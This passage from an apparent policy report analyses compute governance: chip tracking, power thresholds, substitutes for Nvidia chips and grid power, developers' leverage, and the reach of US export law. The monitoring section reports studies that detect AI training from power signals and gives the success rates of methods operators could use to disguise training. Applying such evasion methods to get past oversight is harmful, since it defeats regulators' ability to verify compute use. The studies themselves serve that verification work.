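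Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor from the factory onwards, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites that need not be conspicuous. However, tracking shows where chips are but not whether anyone is using them. For example, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong were easy to locate but were not in use.

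### Converting the export threshold into megawatts

The November rule is a good test of how much a regulator could learn from electricity alone. Passing its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP takes 758 H200s or 758 H100s, because the two chips have the same peak speed.

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. With Epoch AI's 14 percent for equipment outside the servers and its peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the power works out as follows:

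IT power = 758 × 1.275 × 1.14 = about 1,100 kilowatts

site power = 1,100 × 1.2 to 1.4 = about 1.3 to 1.5 megawatts

Newer chips do more computation per watt, so reaching the same threshold takes less power. In eight-chip servers rated at 14.3 kilowatts each, the 334 B200s that pass it draw about 0.7 megawatts of IT power, and the whole site draws 0.8 to 0.95 megawatts. Two racks of Rubin GPUs, which also pass the threshold, would draw between 0.4 and 0.8 megawatts in total.

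The table converts other thresholds into H100s on the same assumptions.

| Threshold | Level | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU data center energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 340 |
| November 2026 export rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |
| Large load, as FERC suggested for PJM | 50 megawatts | 25,000 to 29,000 |
| Large load under Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 megawatts | 37,000 to 43,000 |
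| US cluster reporting, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 |

A data center could therefore hold more than thirty times the computing power that the export rule allows without a licence and still be too small to count as a large load under FERC's definition. That makes sense for an electricity regulator, because a megawatt or two matters little to a regional grid, and plenty of factories and hospitals use as much.

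Lowering the threshold would help regulators find more sites, but not necessarily learn what they are used for. The EU requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. That covers a site with 758 H100s and probably one with 334 B200s, but the smallest group of Rubin GPUs that passes the export threshold might fall below 500 kilowatts. Operators report their energy and water use, their waste heat, and how much of their power is renewable. They don't have to report whether they train AI models, or for whom. A European official could learn from the database that a site of the right size exists, but would need another source to find out whether a Chinese developer was renting it.

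The chips in question may also be a small part of a large site. If a 100-megawatt data center rents 758 H100s to a Chinese company, they account for less than 2 percent of its power. The operator could find them in its billing records in a few minutes, but the utility could not identify them, because the site's total power use would look the same if a local bank were renting them.

Some important models don't need a site big enough to stand out. BLOOM, a large language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kilowatts. Frontier developers now use far more, but regulators enforcing a rule on models like BLOOM could not rely on electricity use to find them.

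### Can power use reveal the workload?

Training a model and running it for users (called inference) need similar amounts of power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training, measured hour by hour, to a large, fairly steady industrial load, while demand from inference varies with users' requests. Many factories also draw steady power, so an ordinary utility meter provides at best a hint that a site is training a model.

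Power readings taken at shorter intervals show more about how chips are being used. When thousands of chips train one model, they draw high power while calculating together, then less while exchanging results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so a meter that averages over 15 minutes doesn't show it.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a faster meter at the site's power input could detect AI training. They simulated a data center with one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside several smaller ones. Their software splits the power readings into frequencies and follows the strongest cycle as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the periods without one. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and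 average each over no more than half a second. Instruments can easily do this, but it is well beyond what a utility needs for billing.

A 1 percent error rate for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues cut this to roughly one per thousand site-days by combining evidence over a longer time. They also tested ways for an operator to hide its activity. The most effective one they found escaped a full day's monitoring in 13 percent of runs, but it nearly doubled the computing needed for training.

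The largest doubt about this result is that it comes entirely from a simulation. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the inference half was devised for the study and has not been checked against real traces. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, and some kinds of inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, might produce a similar cycle.

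Measurements on real hardware exist only for single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the moment in each step when the chip updates the model's weights.

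Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule raised this to at least 98 percent.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it is looking for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that instead records the work an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. On another H200, the system detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site monitoring each of 758 chips would have about 86 false alarms an hour, so inspectors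 would need some way to combine the signals. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a faulty recording can leave the monitor unable to detect training, without any sign that something is wrong.

Putting a sensor on every chip requires physical access to the servers, which could let an inspector learn a good deal by other means. A meter at the site's power input is much easier to install and protect. The simulated result for site-level metering is therefore more important for policy than the chip-level result, and it is also in greater need of a test at a working data center.

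### What still takes an inspector or a disclosure

Even if the meter works perfectly and shows that a 200-megawatt site is training something, the regulator still doesn't know whose model it is, what data went into it, or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. The regulator may not even know how much training has taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could be hiding, because the energy used per operation varies so much with the chip's settings and the type of calculation.

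Chip records leave the same gaps as power readings, but the two are more useful together. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, its site should draw at most about 17 to 20 megawatts at full load. A reading of 40 megawatts would suggest undeclared chips, which an inspector could count. A reading of 5 might mean that many of the chips were idle or that someone had moved them.

A regulator has to rely on cloud providers to learn who is using the computing power, and on developers to learn what they are training. It could require either to disclose this as a condition of a chip licence or a power connection, and an inspector could compare the answers with billing records and training logs. If the law allowed it, an electricity regulator could require disclosure as easily as an export control agency could, but it would have to hire or borrow people who can tell whether the answers are true.

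## What can replace a withheld chip or a refused grid connection?

A developer that can't get the newest AI chips can use older ones, buy Chinese ones, or find ways to do the same work with fewer. A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate its own power or build somewhere else. The money and time these substitutes require set a limit on what a government can ask for in return for access. In late 2026, an American company can replace grid power much more easily than a Chinese company can replace Nvidia's chips.

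### Older and Chinese chips

The easiest replacement for a new Nvidia chip is an older one, because it runs the same software. But older chips use more electricity. Based on Nvidia's server ratings, the older H200 needs about 1.6 times as much power as the B200 for the same 8-bit arithmetic.

The supply of older chips depends on US policy and smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing against looser controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. So far, diverted Nvidia chips have helped China more than licensed H200s.

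Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year is about 880,000 and Nvidia's about 23 million, a gap of roughly 25 times, as Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

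Memory holds Huawei back most. Half of this year's chips are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use HBM that was smuggled or came from a stockpile of Samsung parts, which should run out this year. Only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

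Many of these substitutes also came from the supply chain they were supposed to replace. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC had made the processors in most of Huawei's previous Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Better enforcement at TSMC and the Korean memory makers therefore protects their own products and also makes the Chinese alternative scarcer.

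In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that four buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three of the buildings were operating, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The interval is wide partly because satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so they inferred the chips from Huawei's sales about four months earlier.

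Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, which is about 14 times as much as Horinger and more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### What DeepSeek does with Huawei's chips

Software is a problem as well as speed on paper. Epoch AI says Chinese developers have preferred Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

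Since then the software has improved. In April 2026 Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Baptista reported for Reuters. A Huawei-led team also used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chip and said the system was already handling substantial user traffic. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text) over a two-hour period. Half of them got the start of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (Lian, 2026) reports that each chip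 brought in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices.

Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the version of the chip that DeepSeek used. At $17 an hour, a chip in constant use would bring in that much in seven weeks. DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, most of the input was text already processed and stored, and the company has other costs. Even so, the margin is large enough to show that Chinese chips are a commercial substitute for running models. It is much less certain whether they can train a frontier model from start to finish.

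### Doing the same work with fewer chips

Developers short of chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently. According to Aesop Academy (2026), DeepSeek says that for inputs of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs about a quarter of the computation per token of its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of the conversation. For that kind of work, the change is equivalent to having about four times as many chips. The saving is probably smaller on short requests, because the new design mainly reduces the computation and memory needed for long ones.

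Better methods haven't removed the need for hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that when DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it expected to lower the price once Huawei could make more Ascend 950s. This suggests chips were still limiting how many users DeepSeek could serve.

Published efficiency methods can help a company without Nvidia chips reach a given level of capability, but its American competitors can use the same methods on far more hardware, so the methods may change little for a government trying to keep a lead. They matter more to a government trying to keep everyone below some dangerous capability, because a fixed limit on computing power will allow more capable models each year.

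| Substitute for a new US chip | Cost | Lead time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Nvidia chips, such as the H200 | about 1.6 times the power of B200s | short if in stock, but needs licences or smugglers | 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | around $20,000 for a 950DT | about 4 months from sale to use | 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s |
| More efficient methods | research time, then little to copy | months to develop | up to a fourfold saving on very long inputs |

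### Can abundant electricity make up for worse chips?

To some extent, chips and electricity can replace each other. The computing power available to a developer depends on whichever runs out first:

compute = the smaller of (number of chips × speed per chip) and (power for chips × speed per watt)

A Chinese chip with 40 percent of the performance per watt of an American one would need 2.5 times as much power (1 ÷ 0.4) to do the same work. Patel and colleagues found almost exactly this ratio when they compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 chips. The Huawei system is nearly twice as fast but draws 4.1 times the power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives slightly different power figures, which imply 2.3 times as much power for the same work.

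A developer with plenty of cheap electricity can afford to run less efficient chips. Tom's Hardware reports 2025 prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some parts of China. To match one gigawatt of GB200s, a Chinese developer would need 2.5 gigawatts, and at that price the additional 1.5 would cost about $740 million a year. By comparison, the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt site costs $30 billion. A developer in northern Virginia that needed another 1.5 gigawatts might have to wait years for it, however much it was willing to pay.

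*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's expansion of its power supply as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. The extra electricity helps by making inefficient chips worth running, keeping old ones in service, and letting Huawei connect large numbers of weak chips with optical links that use a lot of power.

But electricity can't replace chips that don't exist. If Horinger's four buildings are about equal in size, the site gets roughly 380 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment. Google's Omaha site gets 840, so by this rough measure Horinger needs 2.2 times as much power for the same computing power. At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need a little over two gigawatts. According to Patel and colleagues, China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has.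 That is something like 100 gigawatts a year, so China could power many times Huawei's output and still be short of computing power.

The extra power that Ascend chips need may also grow. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that held for ordinary work, matching one gigawatt of Rubin chips with Ascend 910Cs would take about 13.5 gigawatts (2.5 × 5.4). The real figure is probably lower, because the Ascend 950 is newer than the 910C and Nvidia has reason to advertise its best case.

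The same arithmetic makes new chips more valuable to a developer that is short of power. If its grid connection is fixed at 100 megawatts, it can't make up for being refused the latest chips by running more of the old ones.

### Building a power plant at the data center

*Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas, June 2026), a study by the market research company Cleanview, counted 59 American data centers that planned to build about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation, more than a quarter of all data center capacity planned in the country. By November the total had passed 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, had already counted 189 gigawatts by the middle of the year. Its analyst said it was nearly impossible to tell which proposals had a real chance, according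 to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026).

Most of these plants don't exist yet. In June Cleanview counted about 2 gigawatts in operation, three-quarters of it at the Colossus sites near Memphis. Sixty percent of the planned capacity was still at the announcement or early planning stage. In November Cleanview counted 4.9 gigawatts in operation and 15.8 under construction.

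The construction figure is hard to compare with June's, which was only 1.1 gigawatts. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, put the growth since June at roughly fourfold, so Cleanview probably changed how it counts when it launched a new tracker in October. Still, the operating total is already close to the 5 gigawatts that Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gave as its low estimate for the end of 2027. (The high one was 13.)

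In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of this market.

Developers mostly avoid the largest and most efficient gas turbines, because of the long queues for them. Only one of the projects in Cleanview's June study planned to use them. The others had found smaller machines:

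- Mobile turbines arrive on trailers. GE Vernova says that it can install a 35-megawatt model in 14 days. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, went from site work to running its first chips at Colossus in about four months.
- Some turbines use designs or parts from aircraft engines. Crusoe, the builder of the Stargate site in Abilene, ordered ten in December 2024 and finished installing them, 360 megawatts in all, in January 2026. It has also ordered 1.21 gigawatts of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.
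- Gas-fired piston engines produce only a few megawatts each, so a big site needs hundreds. The developer of a campus in West Virginia ordered 2 gigawatts of them from Caterpillar in January 2026, for delivery between that September and August 2027.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, which produces about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than a turbine does. The leading maker, Bloom Energy, can build about 1 gigawatt a year and plans to reach 2 by the end of 2026.

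These alternatives weaken the case for turbines as a chokepoint. Caterpillar and GE Vernova each account for about a third of the equipment that Cleanview could identify in permits, and three other makers bring the total to 94 percent. The market is about as concentrated as one with four equal-sized suppliers. But new companies keep entering the business, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the big turbine makers "proved far easier than many had feared". *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site equipment.

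Prices are harder to estimate, but one contract gives an idea. In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius agreed to pay Bloom up to $2.6 billion over ten years, with about 250 megawatts guaranteed in the first phase. If the fees cover only that phase, they come to about $119 per megawatt-hour, perhaps not counting the gas, compared with the roughly $85 that American industrial customers pay for grid power. If the contract also covers later phases, the price is lower.

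Developers that build on-site plants still depend on the government, because the plants need air permits and usually a gas pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a Stargate site that was to have 2.45 gigawatts of its own power, and in New Jersey Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant meant to serve Microsoft. But regulators normally judge these permits on pollution and land use, so they would have as much trouble as utilities in refusing one over AI safety. Developers can also choose friendlier states. Ohio approves on-site plants within 45 days, without a public hearing, and five states have 83 percent of the planned capacity.

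Rules for grid customers can speed up the move away from the grid. Thomas suggests that Texas's Senate Bill 6, which lets the grid operator disconnect large loads during shortages, may have encouraged on-site generation there. A safety condition attached only to grid connections would probably do the same, which would also harm the environment. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that the gas plants announced for US data centers would add emissions equal to 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 total.

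### Batteries, reactors and other places

Batteries can't replace a grid connection because they only store power. Meta plans to install 678 megawatt-hours of them beside a 350-megawatt gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, enough to run the site for less than two hours. Their main purpose is to absorb the sudden swings in demand from AI training, which gas generators can't follow. According to S&P Global, they can also reduce the need for diesel backup and make a site's demand more flexible. That flexibility can help a developer get an interruptible connection sooner.

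Nuclear power is years away for anyone who needs a new reactor. Meta has a deal with the start-up Oklo for a 1.2-gigawatt campus that might start operating around 2030. The most recent large reactors in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade to build and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. Meta has also agreed to buy 2.1 gigawatts from existing nuclear plants, but it still needs the grid to deliver that power.

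Trying another utility costs less, though good locations are running out. The wait for a connection in northern Virginia has reached seven years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country's grids as a whole to have no spare capacity for new loads by 2027. They also describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and then delay it to 2029. Many utilities also want large deposits and minimum payments like those in Ohio, according to Latitude Media.

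A developer could also split one large project into several smaller ones. Twenty sites of 50 megawatts add up to a gigawatt, and a grid that couldn't supply them all in one place might have room for them separately. Running models for users works well this way. Training is harder, because chips at different sites have to exchange results over long distances. But Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, so Thomas goes too far in writing that training needs all the computing power in one place. A regulator could respond by counting linked sites together, as the November export rule does.

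| Substitute for a refused connection | Cost | Lead time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines | less efficient than large turbines | 14 days to install one, about 4 months for a site | 1.5 GW at the Colossus sites, including other turbines |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | about $1,000 per kilowatt in the Boom order, equipment only | 13 months at Abilene | 360 MW at Abilene |
| Gas piston engines | less efficient than large turbines | 8 to 19 months for the West Virginia order | 2 GW in that order |
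| Fuel cells | up to about $119 per MWh in the Nebius deal, perhaps plus gas | under a year planned for Nebius | Bloom can make about 1 GW a year |
| Batteries | about $430 million of sales to xAI | 324 MW in place at Colossus within about a year | an hour or two of supply |
| New nuclear plants | about $16,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle | around 2030 at the earliest | 1.2 GW planned for Meta |
| Another utility or state | deposits, payment for unused power | months to 7 years | little spare capacity left |
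| Several linked sites | fibre, duplicated equipment, slower training | depends on the slowest site | 20 sites of 50 MW for 1 GW |

### What conditions would a developer accept?

The most a government can ask for depends on the developer's outside option:

costliest acceptable condition = value of access − value of the outside option

The formula gives an upper limit on what a government can demand. A developer may bluff, or turn down terms it could easily meet because it fears worse ones later. The formula is still a useful check on whether a government is asking for more than its leverage can support.

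Take a one-gigawatt data center and suppose that on-site power costs $40 per megawatt-hour more than grid power. The $40 is only an illustration, though it is in line with the Nebius contract. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full load the site pays an additional

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $40 = about $350 million a year

Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Microsoft's contract with Nebius supports this estimate, since it is paying $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts, or $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. The premium for on-site power is therefore about 3 percent of revenue. Even a premium of $100 per megawatt-hour would be less than a tenth of revenue.

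That revenue comes from renting out computing capacity. A developer that sells the output of its own models may earn far more. An August headline from SemiAnalysis put revenue from inference at $100 billion per gigawatt-year. If that figure is roughly right, the premium would barely affect the developer.

Time matters much more than the price of electricity. If the developer already has its chips, a year's delay wastes about $6 billion of their working life. Measured as lost revenue minus the cost of the unused electricity, the loss is about $9 to $11 billion. The table applies the formula to several situations.

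| The developer's best alternative to the grid | What it loses by refusing the terms |
|---|---|
| On-site power, ready at the same time | about $350 million a year |
| On-site power, ready a year later, with chips already bought | $6 to $11 billion once, then $350 million a year |
| On-site power, ready a year sooner | nothing at first, then $350 million a year once the grid connection would have been ready |
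| No other power, nothing built yet | roughly $2 to $4 billion a year in profit |
| No other power, site finished | roughly $9 to $11 billion a year |

The $2 to $4 billion is the revenue left after paying for the hardware over five years, the buildings over fifteen, and the electricity. It is probably too high, because it doesn't subtract staff costs, interest or tax.

Developers now commonly plan to use on-site power that is available sooner than a grid connection. Meta intends to run its El Paso data center on its own gas generators for five years and may connect it to the grid afterwards. A utility that tried to impose safety terms on such a project could only threaten to withhold cheaper power later, because the site could open without the grid.

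Still, $350 million a year would pay for about a thousand specialists at $350,000 each. Even a developer with a good alternative might well accept testing, audits and better security in return for a grid connection, but it would not agree to leave the site idle for six months, which would cost around $5 billion.

The same calculation for chips gives a much wider range. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia's B300 as from Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If the cost of all $30 billion of computing hardware in a one-gigawatt site rose by that ratio, a developer using Huawei's chips would have to spend about $100 billion. Spread over five years, the additional cost is $14 billion a year, or about 40 times the premium for on-site power. For work limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic, the two chips perform about equally per dollar, so the premium might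 be close to zero. Generating a model's answers is often limited this way, which helps explain why DeepSeek can run its service on Huawei's chips at a profit.

Quantity is a bigger problem than price. At the density of Google's Omaha site, a gigawatt of computing equipment amounts to about 840,000 H100 equivalents, nearly Huawei's entire 2026 output. One favoured Chinese developer might find enough substitutes for a site like that, but there would not be enough for the whole Chinese AI industry.

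### Which input is scarce now?

Denying a developer chips or power limits it only if it is short of that resource. A developer with powered data centers but too few chips to fill them can be refused its next grid connection and still run as much AI that year.

There is good evidence of both shortages in the United States. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Crusoe's chief executive told his counterpart at Boom that he had bought every turbine he could get and still had racks of GPUs without power. The rush to build on-site power plants supports their accounts, because companies wouldn't build their own plants if they could simply connect to the grid.

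Four months after Nadella's remark, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described limited supplies of memory and of wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, along with constraints on data centers. Chiam, Xie and Wang thought Anthropic would have grown even faster with more computing power. The memory shortage seems to have lasted, since Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship GPU because of high costs and limited supply.

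Analysts also disagree about how much the lack of power equipment is delaying data center construction. In April 2026 Bloomberg blamed a shortage of electrical parts for slowing construction, and other outlets turned this into a claim that companies would delay or cancel half of the year's new American capacity. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and recommend checking each project's filings.

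These accounts can all be true, because companies differ. Microsoft lacked finished buildings with power in 2025, while a developer that had secured sites early would have run short of chips first. Even within one company, the limit can change when a substation opens or a shipment arrives.

In China, the evidence more clearly suggests that chips are the main constraint. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the country was short of chips rather than power, and Huawei's output since then fits that view. A foreign government could do little to a Chinese developer by making electricity scarcer, but every H200 or stack of memory it keeps out still limits the developer's computing capacity.

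The evidence suggests that grid connections are scarce for American developers, but that electricity is available to those who will pay more and build quickly. Advanced chips have fewer substitutes. This difference could change if chip factories expand faster than power plants, or if states start refusing air permits for on-site gas generation. A safety condition in a twenty-year power contract would outlast several such changes, and the developer would have the most reason to challenge it when power was easy to get.

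## Does an energy lever stop at the border while chip controls reach abroad?

A government can generally refuse electricity only to sites on its own territory, although some parts of the energy supply chain cross borders. US conditions on electricity can therefore influence a company building in Ohio but usually not one building in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi, and strict conditions might only drive data centers out of Ohio. The United States can refuse AI chips to developers almost anywhere abroad, but its export law doesn't restrict chips that American companies buy and use at home.

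### How US law follows a chip made in Taiwan

A country's laws normally apply on its own territory and to its own citizens and companies. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions for different goods and destinations, and the one for AI chips is paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

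Suppose TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a distributor in Malaysia buys the server. The distributor now wants to sell it to the Thai subsidiary of a Chinese company. No American takes part in that sale, but the distributor still has to work through four questions:

1. Does the rule cover this product? It does, because the H200 is on the US control list under 3A090.
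2. Did American technology help to make it? The chip may come directly from listed American technology or software, such as design tools. Otherwise it is enough that the factory, or one major piece of equipment in it, is itself a product of American technology. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, and TSMC's factories contain many American machines.
3. Does the rule cover the destination? BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists only certain countries, along with Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this to the whole world, and the worldwide scope survived that rule's repeal, as Morrison Foerster point out.
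4. Does this particular sale need a licence? The first three answers only establish that US law applies. The usual licensing tests come next, and because the buyer's parent company is Chinese, the distributor needs a licence.

A Malaysian company selling a Taiwanese server in Thailand therefore has to apply to the US government, and so does anyone who later buys the server and wants to resell it to a similar customer.

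The force of US chip controls abroad depends on the penalties behind them. The United States can't send police to Taiwan, but TSMC relies on American machines, American engineers to maintain them, and American customers for most of its revenue. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over processors that reached Huawei. A small trading company with no American business has much less to lose, which is one reason chips are usually diverted further down the supply chain.

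The rule can also apply legally without having much effect. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break US export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them, but Chinese developers kept using the chips.

### Why the rule depends on American technology and on allies

If a factory used no American machines, software or designs, the rule wouldn't cover its chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that export controls give China a reason to build such an industry. Ball thinks China will inevitably succeed, and that controls on computing hardware will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. He may be right about the outcome, but the timing matters. Huawei's 2026 output has about a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on foreign memory.

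The United States also needs other governments to restrict exports, because its own share of the supply chain is not enough. ASML builds its EUV lithography machines in the Netherlands, though their light source comes from San Diego. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older machines too. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls the same year. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring its exporters to get permission before supplying Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC.

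American officials could try to impose all this through US law, but they have mostly preferred to let allies write their own rules. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. This avoids a dispute over jurisdiction, but it lets the Dutch or Japanese government loosen part of the system by itself. The Dutch government has a commercial reason to do so, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

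American export controls can also hurt allies. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of. The rule would have covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. An ally that expects this sort of trouble may be slower to help next time.

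### American companies that run data centers abroad

The United States can also influence foreign data centers because American companies run many of them. International law generally lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they operate. A cloud company based in Seattle has to obey American law in Frankfurt or Mumbai, though it also has to obey local law.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity to find news reports, government announcements and industry sources, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some finished and some only planned, with a combined value of $360 billion. They also recorded who runs each site or provides its cloud services.

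American companies run only 18 percent of the projects, but those account for 48 percent of the money. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share rises to 56 percent of the money. Chinese companies have 5 percent of the total. Richardson and colleagues then add the sites on American soil, which they put at 54 percent of world capacity:

54 + 0.48 × 46 = about 76 percent

US law might apply to about three-quarters of the world's data center capacity, either because of where the site is or because of who runs it.

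That figure could be wrong in either direction. The study names no operator for 36 percent of the money. If American companies ran the same share of those projects as of the others, the total would be nearly 89 percent. But the list contains very little from China, which publishes less about its data centers. McGeady and Riess, in *Great Power Competition*, put 45 percent of world capacity in the United States and 25 percent in China. If American companies run nothing in China and about half of what is left, US law applies to

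45 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent

This is probably closer to the truth for data centers of all kinds. The search question also included "sovereign" computing projects, so the list may overrepresent projects that governments promoted. The list ends in September 2024, before most of the large Gulf projects. Even 60 percent is a very large share for one country.

Legal authority over an operator doesn't give the United States control of the building. The host country might order the operator to ignore US rules, and the operator would have to break one country's law or the other's. But operators can do things a chip exporter can't, such as identifying customers, recording what they use and closing their accounts. They can also apply a new rule to chips they installed years ago. Richardson and colleagues consider operators the most far-reaching lever the United States has after chip export controls.

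### The gap at home

OpenAI doesn't need a licence from BIS to buy Nvidia chips for a site in Texas. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip controls, authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026), and a sale between two American companies for use in Texas is none of these. The US government therefore has more say over a Malaysian company's 758 H200s than over an American company's half a million chips.

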